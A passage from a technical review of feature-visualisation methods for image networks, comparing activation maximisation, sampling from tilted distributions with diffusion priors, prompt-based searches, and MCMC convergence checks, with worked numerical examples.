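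A single LDAM sample can look like static, so the program can display a moving average of recent samples. Averaging 200 independent images would make the static about 14 times weaker, but successive samples from a chain are not independent, so the actual reduction is smaller. The average also merges different kinds of image, as when averaging Erhan and colleagues' samples sometimes superimposed two digits.

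This makes one of the main findings hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues compared an ordinary digit classifier with one whose weights were averaged over the last five rounds of training. For the digit 4, the average of the samples had one vertical black stripe for the ordinary network and many for the weight-averaged one. They conclude that the second network responds to a more diverse set of images, but the average would look the same if every sample contained many stripes.

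The evidence for LDAM consists of case studies, judged by eye, on handwritten digits and the photograph datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Jiang and colleagues assumed that burn-in, the early part of a chain that still depends on its starting point, was over once the activation had passed a threshold and become stable. A chain stuck on one kind of ship can pass this informal test, so comparing images from several chains with different starts would be a better check.

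### Images in a chosen range of activation

All these methods favour high activations, but many real images activate a unit only moderately. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020), in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, generate images whose activation lies within a chosen range, such as 40 to 50. The inverse set is the set of all natural-looking images x for which

z₁ ≤ s(x) ≤ z₂

The unit in the earlier example has activation 3x₁ + 4x₂, with both pixels limited to between 0 and 1. Images with activations from 3 to 4 include (1, 0) and (0, 1), so either pixel alone can produce a moderate activation. The maximum is 7, at (1, 1), and someone who saw only that image might think the unit needed both pixels to be bright.

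To find varied members of the set, Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán use the PPGN generator and maximise

Σ ‖E(G(hᵢ)) − E(G(hⱼ))‖²

over all pairs of images, while requiring every activation to stay in range. E is CaffeNet up to the layer that the generator inverts, so the distance measures differences in features instead of pixels. When they measured the distance directly between the codes, some numbers in the codes became extreme and the images had large white spots.

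Optimising hundreds of images together takes too much memory, so the program starts with ten random codes and optimises them until all ten images are in range, which takes about four minutes. It then takes single gradient steps away from these images and from each other, and keeps each new image that is in range. In most experiments it needed about 85 such steps to find another 490 images.

For a hidden unit known to respond to faces, images that produced activations from 170 to 200 were mostly human faces, while dog faces began to appear between 260 and 300. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán conclude that the unit prefers furry faces. A search for the maximum might therefore have shown only dogs and missed the unit's response to people. For the "volcano" unit, images at higher activations contained more lava and smoke. Some images in its inverse set showed lava flowing through water with no volcano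 visible. The method can also require the activations of two units to fall within set ranges at the same time, for example to find images that contain a face and also activate the "toilet paper" unit.

Despite its name, the method does not sample in the strict sense. Its objective contains no probability distribution over images and pushes the generated images apart, as the diversity term of Cadena and colleagues does, so the output does not show how common each kind of image is. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán compare the later steps to a random walk and say they are "not trying to optimize anything", but each step still follows the gradient of the diversity objective.

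Stopping the search early may help, because a sum of distances over all pairs can be large for two groups of near-duplicates. The smallest distance, which Cadena and colleagues use, doesn't have this problem. An unfinished search may cover the range between the two groups better, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán compared 500 images per class with images from PPGN, by the average distance between pairs:

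| Class | Inverse-set method | PPGN |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 5.58 | 4.82 |
| Cardoon | 6.00 | 4.99 |
| Toilet paper | 5.83 | 4.79 |

The distances use the same features that the inverse-set method maximises, so they favour it. PPGN also had no restriction on its range of activations. The figures show that the inverse-set method spreads its images out, but a measure that neither method optimises would give a fairer comparison.

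### XDream

All the methods above need a gradient, which a researcher recording from a living brain cannot compute. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) searches a generator's codes using only the measured responses. Xiao and Kreiman tested it on units in artificial networks, where they could compare its results with the units' responses to more than 1.4 million photographs.

XDream starts with 20 random codes, decodes them into images and measures the unit's response to each. Codes that gave higher responses are more likely to become parents of the next generation. Each new code takes half of its numbers from one parent and half from another, and XDream then adds random changes to half of these numbers. After 500 generations, the unit has responded to 10,000 images. This genetic algorithm uses randomness, but selection always favours higher activation, so the codes do not follow a chosen probability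 distribution.

For CaffeNet's "goldfish" unit, the activation levelled off after about 300 generations and the best final image reached 72.42. The best of all the photographs reached 40.55, and the best of 10,000 random ones reached 30.67. Xiao and Kreiman tested about 100 units in each of four layers in seven networks. The optimised images activated the units significantly more than the best photographs did in every layer except one early layer in each of two Inception networks.

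Ten sets of random starting codes gave similar final activations, with a standard deviation below 10 per cent. The images differed in their pixels but had similar colours and shapes. When Xiao and Kreiman blended two final codes for units in later layers, the image halfway between them activated the unit less than the image from either code did. The two runs may therefore have reached separate peaks, or opposite ends of a curved region of high activation.

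Starting from photographs made more difference. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, chose the 20 best, 20 middling or 20 worst photographs for each unit and converted them into codes. They divided the final activation by the activation for the best photograph. With the conversion method that showed the larger effect, each move from worst to middling or from middling to best raised the median of this ratio by 0.353 in the output layer, but by only 0.044 in an early layer. For output units, starting from the best photographs instead of the worst therefore added about 0.7 times the activation for the best photograph. So the agreement between random starts does not mean that they had reached the highest possible activation.

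Xiao and Kreiman also tested noisy responses, since a living neuron does not respond identically each time it sees the same image. They replaced each activation with a random count from a Poisson distribution with the same mean. For a mean of 40, the standard deviation is 6.3, or 16 per cent of the mean, and for a mean of 4 it is 2, or 50 per cent. They compared the genetic algorithm with two methods that estimate a gradient from small changes to the code. Without noise, the genetic algorithm did slightly worse in the higher layers. With noise, all three methods did worse, but the genetic algorithm was at least as good as the others in every layer tested. The simpler of the two gradient methods did worst throughout and often failed to find an image that strongly activated the unit. Units in CaffeNet's lower layers tend to have higher activations and therefore relatively less noise, so the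 results are not a fair comparison between layers.

Xiao and Kreiman compared eight generators, each trained to invert a different layer of CaffeNet, with a direct search over pixels. Generators based on the fourth convolutional layer or higher worked about equally well, although the one based on the output layer was somewhat worse. Searching pixels worked poorly except for units in an early layer, where nearly every option did well. The 2020 paper also reports that a generator trained on photographs of places performed about as well as one trained mainly on objects. However, all these generators belong to one family, and their input codes are features of a network much like those being explained. Xiao and Kreiman suggest that this similarity may make the search unusually easy, and they leave tests of generators that do not use such features, such as BigGAN, to future work.

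## Diffusion models as the prior

PPGN and XDream use generators trained to invert the features of one classifier. A diffusion model can be trained on images alone, so its prior need not depend on any classifier's features.

### Removing noise in steps

Training takes a photograph x₀ and mixes it with Gaussian noise n:

xₜ = √aₜ·x₀ + √(1 − aₜ)·n

The number aₜ falls from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest. A network learns to predict the noise n from the noisy image xₜ and the level t. With aₜ = 0.64, a pixel value of 0.5 and a noise value of −1 give a noisy value of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the network predicts −0.9 for the noise, solving the equation for the clean value gives (−0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9)/0.8 = 0.425.

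Many photographs could have produced the same noisy image, and the network learns to predict something close to their average. At high noise levels, the estimated clean image is therefore a blur. To generate a new image, a program starts from pure noise, estimates the clean image, moves part of the way towards that estimate, and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. It repeats these steps until no noise remains.

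The predicted noise, divided by −√(1 − aₜ), approximates the gradient of the log-density of noisy images at noise level t. PPGN's denoising autoencoder uses the same relation at a single noise level, while a diffusion model covers the whole range from pure noise to clean images.

### Guiding the process with a model of monkey neurons

As in Langevin sampling, adding a unit's gradient at each step can steer the generation. However, the networks researchers want to explain usually work on clean images, and most steps involve noisy ones. An earlier method, classifier guidance, solved this by training a classifier on noisy images.

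That solution was impractical for Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues, in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (2023). They wanted to explain neurons in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain, using networks that predict how 1,244 recorded neurons respond to an image. Training such a network on noisy images would have meant showing noisy images to the animals. Their method instead passes the estimated clean image, x̂₀, to the existing network. It computes the gradient with respect to the noisy image and uses it to change the predicted noise n̂:

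n̂ ← n̂ + λ∇E(x̂₀)

E is an energy, a function that is lower for more desirable images. Here it is the negative of the neuron's predicted response, and λ sets the guidance strength. An ordinary denoising step then uses the changed prediction. Neither network needs retraining. With a different energy, the same procedure can reconstruct an image from the responses of many neurons.

Pierzchlewicz and colleagues rescale the gradient to length 1 and keep λ constant, so their method would treat two neurons identically if one's responses were always ten times the other's. In the tilted distribution, by contrast, multiplying s(x) by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. The method therefore produces plausible images with high predicted responses, but these images are not draws from the tilted distribution for a known β.

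The prior also adds details that the neuron model cannot detect. Because the diffusion model generates 256 by 256 pixel colour images and the neuron models take 100 by 100 greyscale ones, the program shrinks each image and averages its three colour channels before computing the response. Changing a colour without changing that average does not affect the response, so the colours in the final picture are not evidence about the neuron.

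### The closest distribution to the prior

Zhou and colleagues start from the distribution they want and then build a sampler for it. They measure the distance of a distribution q from the prior p by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(q‖p) = average over q of log[q(x)/p(x)]

which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. They then look for the q with the smallest divergence among all those whose average activation is at least m.

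To see why the answer is the tilted distribution, let q_β(x) = p(x)exp(βs(x))/Z and take any other distribution q. Substituting the formula for q_β into the definition gives

KL(q‖q_β) = KL(q‖p) − β·E_q[s] + log Z

where E_q[s] is the average activation under q. The left side cannot be negative, so KL(q‖p) is at least β·E_q[s] − log Z. If q meets the requirement, this is at least βm − log Z. The tilted distribution attains that minimum when its own average activation is exactly m, and no other distribution does, because the left side is zero only when q equals q_β.

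The required average m also determines β. As β increases, the average activation rises at a rate equal to the variance of the activation under q_β. A program can therefore find the right β by trying a value, checking the average and narrowing the range. If the prior's average is already m or more, β is 0 and q_β is the prior.

The derivation doesn't determine which m to choose, and it uses closeness to natural images as a proxy for how well people can understand the result. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that realism and interpretability are different, and that a natural-image prior may hide unnatural patterns that the network responds to.

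### Cut-offs and single images

Keeping only the images that activate a unit most imposes a stricter requirement, because every image has to exceed a threshold. The closest distribution to the prior is then the prior restricted to those images and rescaled. Suppose a unit responds to mesh patterns and the prior contains only three images:

| Image | Activation | Prior | Cut-off above 0 | Tilted, β = 1.1 |
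|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Barred window | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Wire fence | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The cut-off and tilted distributions both have an average activation of 1.5, but the cut-off distribution has a divergence of 0.69 from the prior, while the tilted one has a divergence of 0.40. Zhou and colleagues prove that the tilted distribution is never further from the prior than the cut-off one when their averages match. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the tilted distribution is by construction the closest one to the prior with that average. However, about one in seven samples from the tilted distribution is a blank wall, which doesn't activate the unit at all.

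A cut-off also gives a lot of weight to images that barely pass it. If activations under the prior follow a standard Gaussian and the threshold is 2, 21 per cent of the images that pass fall between 2 and 2.1, compared with 4 per cent under the tilted distribution with the same average, 2.37. Raising the threshold to 2.1 discards that 21 per cent but raises the average only to 2.46. The same increase under the tilted distribution requires moving about 3.5 per cent of its probability. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian activations, the cut-off is less stable than the tilted distribution at any threshold of zero or more. Sparse features are zero on most images, so the difference may not be the same for them.

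Replacing the cut-off with exponential weights does not help much when the collection of images is fixed. If the two best images have activations of 20 and 18 and β is 5, the best one gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other, so the weighting almost amounts to picking the top image. A generative model can produce more images with similar activations, which a fixed collection may lack.

Activation maximisation takes this further, to the limit of infinite β. The wire fence in the table already has a probability of 99.3 per cent at β = 5, and this approaches 100 per cent as β grows. A regularised search is the same kind of limit, except that the growing number multiplies the whole objective s(x) − λR(x). The result contains no information about how common or varied the other activating images are.

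### The EnergyDPS algorithm

Zhou and colleagues sample from the tilted distribution using energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling (EnergyDPS), which they adapted from a method by Chung and colleagues that reconstructs images from noisy measurements. EnergyDPS starts from pure noise and repeats the same operations at each noise level.

The program first runs the diffusion model on the noisy image xₜ to estimate the clean image x̂₀. It then takes an ordinary denoising step, which combines xₜ with x̂₀ and adds fresh noise, as it would without any unit to explain. Finally, it evaluates the unit on x̂₀, works back through the unit's network and the diffusion model to find the gradient with respect to xₜ, and adds a multiple of it:

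xₜ₋₁ ← (result of the ordinary step) + ζₜβ∇s(x̂₀)

Here ζₜ is the step size for that noise level. Unlike the method for V4 neurons, this update does not normalise the gradient, so stronger activations can have more influence. But ζₜ and β affect the update only through their product, so with the wrong ζₜ, the images come from a distribution with a different tilt from the one β specifies.

The units in the main experiments are sparse features of the image network DINOv3. Each feature has an activation at 256 positions in the image, which the program combines into one score by adding 0.3 times the highest activation to 0.7 times the average over all positions, with negative values counted as zero. A feature that reaches 20 at one position and is zero elsewhere scores about 6, while one that reaches 20 everywhere scores 20. The formula thus favours images that contain the pattern in many places,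 although Zhou and colleagues report that it produced less repetitive texture than the maximum alone.

They also switch the guidance off at any step where the activation exceeds a chosen cap. This prevents a few extreme activations from dominating, but it changes the target distribution. The nearest equivalent is a tilt by exp(β·min(s(x), cap)), under which activation no longer affects the relative probability of images above the cap.

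### When the average clean image misleads

The exact correction for a noisy image takes into account every clean image that could lie behind it. It is

∇log E[exp(βs(x₀)) given xₜ]

where E is the average over those clean images, weighted by their probability. EnergyDPS uses β∇s(x̂₀), which evaluates the unit once, on the average image. Zhou and colleagues prove that a sampler with the exact correction would draw from the tilted distribution. They present EnergyDPS as an approximation to that sampler and don't give a bound on its error.

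The approximation is good when little noise remains, because the possible clean images are then nearly the same. It is exact at every noise level for a Gaussian prior and a unit whose activation is a weighted sum, w·x. It is inaccurate when the possible clean images differ and the unit responds differently to their average than to the individual images.

Suppose a clean image is a single number, equally likely to be −1 or 1, and the unit computes s(x) = max(0, 4x − 2). Its activation is 0 at −1 and 2 at 1, so the tilted distribution with β = 1 gives 1 a probability of 0.88. If the noisy value is 0 and aₜ = 0.5, both clean values are equally likely. Their average is 0, where the unit's activation and gradient are both zero. EnergyDPS therefore gives no push, while the exact correction pushes towards 1 with a gradient of about 1.08. EnergyDPS starts to help only when the average passes 0.5,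 when 1 is already three times as likely as −1.

The same thing could happen with photographs. If a noisy image could contain stripes in several positions, the average of those possibilities may be plain grey, and a stripe detector would provide no gradient. Sparse features are probably especially prone to this because they are mostly inactive. Conversely, a unit that detects smooth surfaces might respond strongly to a blurred average even though none of the sharp images being averaged contains a smooth surface. The guidance would then push towards a blend that the prior rarely or never produces.

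Training another network to predict the exact correction could avoid these errors. Contrastive energy prediction learns the correction from noisy images, but a researcher would have to retrain it for each unit and each β. An image network can have thousands of sparse features, so Zhou and colleagues reject this method. EnergyDPS works with any unit that has a usable gradient, but its error is unknown.

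### Searching for a prompt

Diffusion models that generate images from text offer another way to control the prior. Instead of guiding every denoising step, a program can search for a text prompt whose images activate the unit. In Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, the search maximises

average over z of s(G(z, c))

where z is the starting noise, c is the prompt and G is the whole process that turns them into an image.

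A text encoder normally represents each word as a vector. DiffExplainer adjusts some of these vectors, called a soft prompt, directly by gradient ascent, so they need not correspond to real words. The gradient has to pass back through the entire generation process, which would take a great deal of computation with hundreds of denoising steps, so Pennisi and colleagues use a faster type of diffusion model that needs fewer than ten.

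The prompt search draws new starting noise at every update. With fixed noise, the prompt would adapt to that one starting point and no longer produce varied images. Once the search ends, the prompt can produce any number of images from new noise without computing more gradients, whereas EnergyDPS has to compute gradients for each image.

The method samples images but still optimises the prompt. Its objective has no term for closeness to the prior and no target activation. In the three-image example, the best prompt would produce only wire fences. Restarts can also give different results, and Pennisi and colleagues acknowledge that with some seeds the search gets stuck in a local optimum and produces unclear images.

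For some tasks, DiffExplainer also rewards the classifier's confidence in a class. Zhou and colleagues argue that this changes what is explained. If f(x) is the class score and η its weight, the target distribution becomes proportional to p(x)exp(βs(x) + ηf(x)). If the average f(x) has to be higher than the unit alone would give, the images must move away from the unit's own tilted distribution. The objection is fair when the goal is to find what the unit responds to in general, but Pennisi and colleagues wanted to know what a hidden unit contributes to one class, and the same unit may contribute to several.

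### From soft prompts to written explanations

A soft prompt is a list of vectors that nobody can read. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), developed from DiffExplainer, restricts the search to real words. It uses BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words, to fill in the blanks in a sentence. The search keeps BERT's weights fixed and adjusts only a soft prompt placed before the sentence, which changes the words BERT chooses.

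Choosing a word is a discrete step, so it has no useful gradient. DEXTER therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to every word's score, selects the word with the highest result, and uses a smooth approximation of that choice to compute the gradient. Stable Diffusion then generates an image from the completed sentence, and the classifier takes that image as input.

In early tests, the gradient passing back through all these networks was often too small for the search to converge. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added a second objective with a shorter path. For each slot, the program tracks each word's average result so far and trains the soft prompt to make BERT choose the word with the best average. Using averages keeps a single lucky image from deciding the choice. In a test on 30 classes, using prompts with several optimised words, the second objective raised the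 share of images that activated the intended class from about 12% to about 75%.

DEXTER can then turn the images into a written report. It generates 50 images for a class, a vision-language model writes a caption for each, and the same model then summarises what the captions suggest about the classifier's biases. To check for invented explanations, Carnemolla and colleagues took the most prominent visual cue from each report and added it to the image prompt. The classifier's activation rose, which suggests that those cues affect the classifier, but the test can't reveal important cues that the report left out.

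They describe the method as "data-free" because it needs neither the classifier's training images nor their labels. But it uses BERT, Stable Diffusion, the text encoder and the vision-language model, all trained on large collections of data. Snow in a report on the class "dog sled" might therefore come from what Stable Diffusion usually draws around dogs and sleds.

### What a prompt cannot express

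*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) argues that text guidance is often too imprecise for explaining a classifier. If nobody knows what a unit detects, finding the right description is as hard as explaining the unit. The method therefore optimises the starting noise together with a separate set of conditioning vectors for each denoising step. The sampler adds no further noise, so these inputs fully determine the image, and gradient ascent on them can maximise the activation. This gives much finer control than one prompt, but it is activation maximisation inside a diffusion model. The general objective has no term that keeps the starting noise typical of a Gaussian.

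Zhou and colleagues turn the complaint about text into a theorem. Every prompt produces some distribution of images, and a prompt search can choose only among those distributions. For any such distribution q with an average activation of at least m,

KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q_β‖p) + KL(q‖q_β)

where q_β is the tilted distribution with average activation m. The last term is the extra cost of using prompts. If the only suitable prompt in the three-image example were "something with bars", and it produced windows and fences equally often, its divergence from the prior would be 0.69. The tilted distribution's is 0.40, and the difference of about 0.30 is exactly KL(q‖q_β).

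The inequality would hold for any restricted set of distributions, so it doesn't show that prompts are a poor choice. If some prompt produces a distribution close to the tilted one, the gap is small. For a class such as "ostrich", a suitable prompt probably exists. For a hidden feature that responds to a certain curve at a certain scale, there may be no phrase that describes it and no soft prompt that reliably produces it. Soft prompts can express more than words, so DEXTER should be more restricted than DiffExplainer. The theorem also assumes the same prior p on both sides, whereas EnergyDPS and the prompt methods use different diffusion models in practice.

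Prompts impose this restriction, but they also let a researcher narrow the search. Starting the prompt with "A texture of" or "A shape of" makes DiffExplainer search for textures or shapes that activate a class. Text-to-image models also cover a wide range of subjects, so the result can show something other than the object the class is named after. For the class "bee" in CaffeNet, DiffExplainer produced flowers, while DGN-AM, whose generator learned from photographs of the classifier's own classes, produced bees. A version of DiffExplainer that used real words gave "flower cluster" for the same class in another classifier. A researcher could test this association on real photographs of flowers without bees.

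## How samplers fail to converge or mislead

A search for the maximum can stop at one of several peaks without revealing the others. In the long run, a sampling chain should avoid this by visiting every kind of image in proportion to its probability. In a run of practical length, however, its images may still depend on the starting point or all come from near one peak. Even a sampler that converges can mislead, because its images include whatever features the prior adds.

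### Burn-in

A chain that starts from random noise takes time to reach the images that its target distribution favours, so researchers usually discard the early part of the run, called the burn-in. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), which fits a statistical model with a sampling chain, discards the first 2,500 of 18,000 iterations for this reason.

With a Gaussian prior and a guidance strength of 0, we can work out how long burn-in takes. Each Langevin update multiplies the current image by 1 − ε/2 and adds noise. If ε is 0.01, 37 per cent of the starting image remains after 200 updates and about 0.7 per cent after 1,000. Reducing ε to 0.001 brings the chain closer to its exact target, but it takes about 10,000 updates to reduce the starting image to the same 0.7 per cent.

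### Two modes and a barrier

Discarding the burn-in doesn't help a chain that cannot leave the first mode it reaches. Suppose a unit responds equally strongly to human faces and lion faces, but every route between them passes through images whose activation is at least 2 lower. If the prior gives all these images the same density and β is 5, log q falls by at least 10 from the peak along every route. The chain therefore has to cross an energy barrier of at least 10, where energy is −log q.

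The density at the top of the barrier is lower than at the peaks by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the chain needs roughly 22,000 attempts for each crossing. Even if every step counted as an attempt, a chain of 200 steps would have less than a 1 per cent chance of crossing. It would produce only human faces, for example, and the samples would not show that the unit also responds to lions. Running many chains would probably reveal both, but the share of chains showing lions would depend on the starting points, as it does for restarts of activation maximisation.

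Stronger guidance ties the images more closely to the unit but makes the chain mix worse. The barrier in this example is β times the dip in activation, so doubling β to 10 raises the barrier to 20, and a crossing then takes about 485 million attempts.

Raising the temperature makes crossing easier. At temperature 2 all energies are halved, so the barrier falls to 5 and a crossing takes about 150 attempts. But the chain then samples a different distribution, proportional to the square root of q. If the peak for human faces were as broad as the one for lions and 4 higher on the log scale, human faces would make up 98 per cent of the draws at temperature 1 and 88 per cent at temperature 2. In high dimensions the images change too. For the Gaussian prior over 150,528 pixel values, the typical distance from the origin grows from 388 to 549, so practically no draw at temperature 2 would be plausible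 at temperature 1. Cooling the chain before keeping an image makes that image plausible again, but the proportions of faces and lions can still be wrong if the chain cools too fast to keep crossing.

Diffusion models largely avoid the barrier because they start at a noise level where the two kinds of face overlap, and they generate each image in a separate run. With guidance, however, the gradient is approximate, and the resulting error can also produce the wrong proportions.

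### Short chains that produce good images

Research on energy-based models shows that a chain's images can look good even when the chain is far from its target distribution. These networks assign lower energies to more probable images. Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images sampled from the model, so in principle every weight update requires samples from a converged chain.

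Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) ignored this requirement in *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*. They ran at most 100 Langevin steps from fresh noise each time and treated the results as proper samples. They call the outcome "a wrong sampler of a wrong model", yet it produced good images. Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares the features that a classifier computes for generated and real images, and lower values mean a closer match. On a collection of celebrity portraits, its FID was 23.0, compared with 32.7 for DCGAN, an established type of generator.

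In a companion paper, *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) found that when such chains keep running, the images become oversaturated and end with much lower energy than real photographs. This happened with every earlier model of this kind that they examined. The realistic images were therefore not typical samples from the models' distributions, which favoured the oversaturated ones.

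Training makes this possible by adjusting the size of the gradient so that the fixed number of steps just covers the distance from noise to a realistic image. In Nijkamp and colleagues' experiments on small photographs, the average gradient was 0.49 with 100 steps, 0.97 with 50 and 7.78 with 5. The gradient multiplied by the number of steps stayed between 38 and 49 in all six settings they tried. Training with a longer chain therefore produces smaller steps along much the same path, without improving mixing.

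For their short chains, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues switched off the random noise added at each step and still got realistic, varied images. All the variety then came from the starting images, so varied output doesn't prove that a procedure is sampling. The dependence on the start also let the team behind the short-run method find a starting image that led to almost any chosen photograph. This would be impossible with a converged chain, whose output no longer depends on where it started. The team counts this dependence as an advantage for a generator, but in an explanation it would mean that part of each picture reflects the starting noise and not the unit.

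Convergence takes far more computation. Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues needed about 20,000 steps per update when they started chains from noise. They reduced this to 500 by storing 10,000 images and continuing their chains from one update to the next, with carefully tuned noise. The long-run images then stayed realistic. But they accept such chains as approximate draws even when no single chain moves between modes, arguing that the starting points already cover the modes.

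Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026) still use short chains. In *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, they train a much larger model with 40 steps and generate images with 60, which gives an FID of 3.82 on ImageNet. With more steps, the images become more typical of their class, but FID gets worse because the samples concentrate on high-density modes. If the chain were approaching the distribution of real photographs, running it longer would not make the match worse. Lee and colleagues describe their sampler as "efficient but biased".

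These findings apply most directly to classifiers trained jointly as energy-based models. *Minimal-Dissipation Learning for Energy-Based Models* (2025) points out that, with very short chains, such training doesn't produce a true energy model of the data. A researcher who samples such a classifier for only as long as the training chains ran will see realistic images that don't have high density under the model. Longer sampling shows more accurately what the network has learned, but the images look worse. A unit in an ordinary network wasn't trained to compensate for a short chain, so there is no reason to expect 100 sampling steps to give good images of it.

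Image quality therefore doesn't show whether a sampler has converged. A chain stuck on human faces can still produce flawless portraits, and a sampler that has converged to the Gaussian prior produces static. FID detects missing variety only by comparing samples with a reference set, and nobody has a set of correct draws from a unit's tilted distribution.

### Convergence diagnostics

The usual test is to run several chains from distant starting points and compare them. Let W be the average variance within a chain, for some quantity such as the activation, and let V be the variance of the chains' averages. For long chains, the diagnostic is

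R̂ = √((W + V)/W)

R̂ is close to 1 when the chains agree. If four chains have average activations of 10, 10, 14 and 14 and a variance of 1 within each chain, the variance of the averages, V, is 5.3 and R̂ is about 2.5, which shows that the chains have not mixed.

Another diagnostic, the effective sample size, is the number of independent draws that would estimate an average equally well. If the correlation between successive draws is 0.9 and is multiplied by 0.9 with each further step, 500 draws are worth about 26 independent ones. *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (2026), a statistical study of curve fitting, reports a median of 87 effective draws out of 500 for its single chains. It also uses four independent chains on selected data sets to check R̂.

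Both diagnostics apply to one quantity at a time. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems*, the effective sample size within the same model was in the thousands for some parameters and in the tens to low hundreds for others. An image has far more quantities to check. If two chains show human faces and two show lions, but all four have the same activation, R̂ for the activation will be 1. Measuring the images with another network's features might reveal the difference, but only if the researcher chooses features that separate faces from lions.

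Neither diagnostic can detect a mode that no chain has visited. Four chains, like a handful of restarts, can easily miss a rare kind of image, and R̂ will then look excellent. The effective sample size can also be large for a chain that explores one mode quickly and never leaves it.

Interpretability papers mostly rely on other evidence. Jiang and colleagues judged burn-in informally, and Nguyen and colleagues evaluated PPGN by the quality and variety of its images. Zhou and colleagues report activations, quality scores and raters' judgements for DINOv3, but they don't measure how results differ between seeds. R̂ isn't designed for their method, which doesn't run a long chain, but they could have checked whether separate batches of images contain the same kinds in the same proportions. Their closest test of convergence uses a two-dimensional problem in which the gradient of the noisy prior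 is known exactly. This test doesn't show how large the error is for photographs.

### Content that comes from the prior

Even perfect convergence doesn't show where an image's content comes from. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent note that if an image made with a generator looks like a face, the generator may have supplied the face, regardless of what the brain region responds to. They therefore search without a learned image prior and describe their method as "prior-free".

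Every search has a prior. Nguyen and colleagues point out that maximising the activation with no penalty amounts to assuming that all images are equally likely. Bladon and Bent build their images from waves on a coarse grid and penalise the energy of the waves. They chose the weight of this penalty by looking at its effect on the pictures. These choices favour broad, smooth patterns.

However, priors differ in what they can add. A penalty on waves can make a picture smoother, but unlike a generator trained on photographs, it contains no information about eyes or mouths. A face found by searching over waves is therefore better evidence than a face from a generator that the model of the brain region responds to facial features.

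A small example shows how a prior can add something that the unit ignores. Let one number measure how clearly an image shows eyes and another how clearly it shows a mouth. The unit's activation equals the first number, so it responds only to eyes. In a prior learned from faces, eyes and mouths nearly always occur together, so suppose the two numbers follow a joint Gaussian with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The table gives the average image that each procedure produces, except in the last row, which gives the single image that the search finds.

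| Procedure | Eyes | Mouth |
|---|---|---|
| Face prior, β = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Face prior, β = 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Prior without the correlation, β = 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Face prior, β = 5, for a unit that responds only to mouths | 4.5 | 5 |
| Search with the norm fixed at 5 and no learned prior | 5 | 0 |

With the face prior and β = 5, the images show a mouth almost as clearly as eyes, although changing the mouth alone would not affect the activation. The images are still correct draws from the tilted distribution.

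The mouth also appears for practically every seed, because its value falls below zero in only about 3 draws in a million. This stability comes entirely from the correlation in the prior, but a researcher could mistake it for strong evidence that the unit detects mouths. A generator that can produce only faces would show a face for every seed, unit and network, so results could look stable even across networks that had learned quite different things.

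High activation also doesn't show that the feature determined the subject of the images. Zhou and colleagues generated images for the same DINOv3 feature while also guiding them with a score that rewards matching a fixed text. As this score rose from 4 to 41, the subject of the images changed completely, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. A prior could likewise change the subject without lowering the activation.

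### Separating the unit from the prior

The simplest check is to sample with β = 0, which shows what the prior produces when the unit has no influence. This detects a generator that draws faces regardless of the unit, but it would not detect the mouth in the table, which appears only after guidance has added the eyes.

Zhou and colleagues ran this check on a feature that seems to respond to heart shapes. Their 2,000 unguided images had an average activation of about 0.001, so the prior rarely produced what the feature detects. They then compared sets of images using the kernel Inception distance, which, like FID, is based on a classifier's features. Two unguided sets were 0.32 apart, while guided sets with average activations of 6.2, 10.3 and 16.2 were 29.7, 49.5 and 64.7 from the unguided images. Guidance clearly changed the images, but we can't tell from the distances which changes the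 feature responds to.

Swapping the prior is more informative, because content that the unit doesn't need should change with the prior. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues replaced their diffusion model, trained on ImageNet's varied photographs, with one trained only on 70,000 images of faces. One automatic image-quality score, QualiCLIP, fell from 0.579 to 0.479, while another, NRQM, hardly changed (6.78 to 6.74). They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the samples and that readers should interpret the explanations relative to the prior.

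But these scores measure how good the images look, and a test for false content would need to check whether features for wings or hearts now produced faces. The face model scored better than MACO on both measures (MACO had 0.423 and 4.49), although a prior limited to faces seems a poor basis for explaining 100 randomly chosen features. The ablation also gives no activations for the face model, so its images may have activated the features less.

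Another check is to explain different units under the same prior. In the table, the eye unit and the mouth unit produce nearly the same image, from which a researcher would learn that this prior hides the difference between them. As with restarts, agreement between seeds means little without this comparison. Zhou and colleagues made a related comparison by applying the same sampler to 100 sparse features and 100 individual neurons. The language model GPT-5.4 rated 74 per cent of the features' image sets as showing a reasonably clear shared concept, against 28 per cent of the neurons' sets. The prior therefore doesn't make every unit look coherent, though the test didn't measure whether anyone could tell one feature's images from another's.

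Researchers can also compare the samples with the results of a pixel search that has no learned prior. If both show eyes but only the samples show a mouth, the mouth probably comes from the prior. This is weaker evidence that the unit doesn't respond to mouths, because a pixel search may return noise and miss content that the unit responds to.

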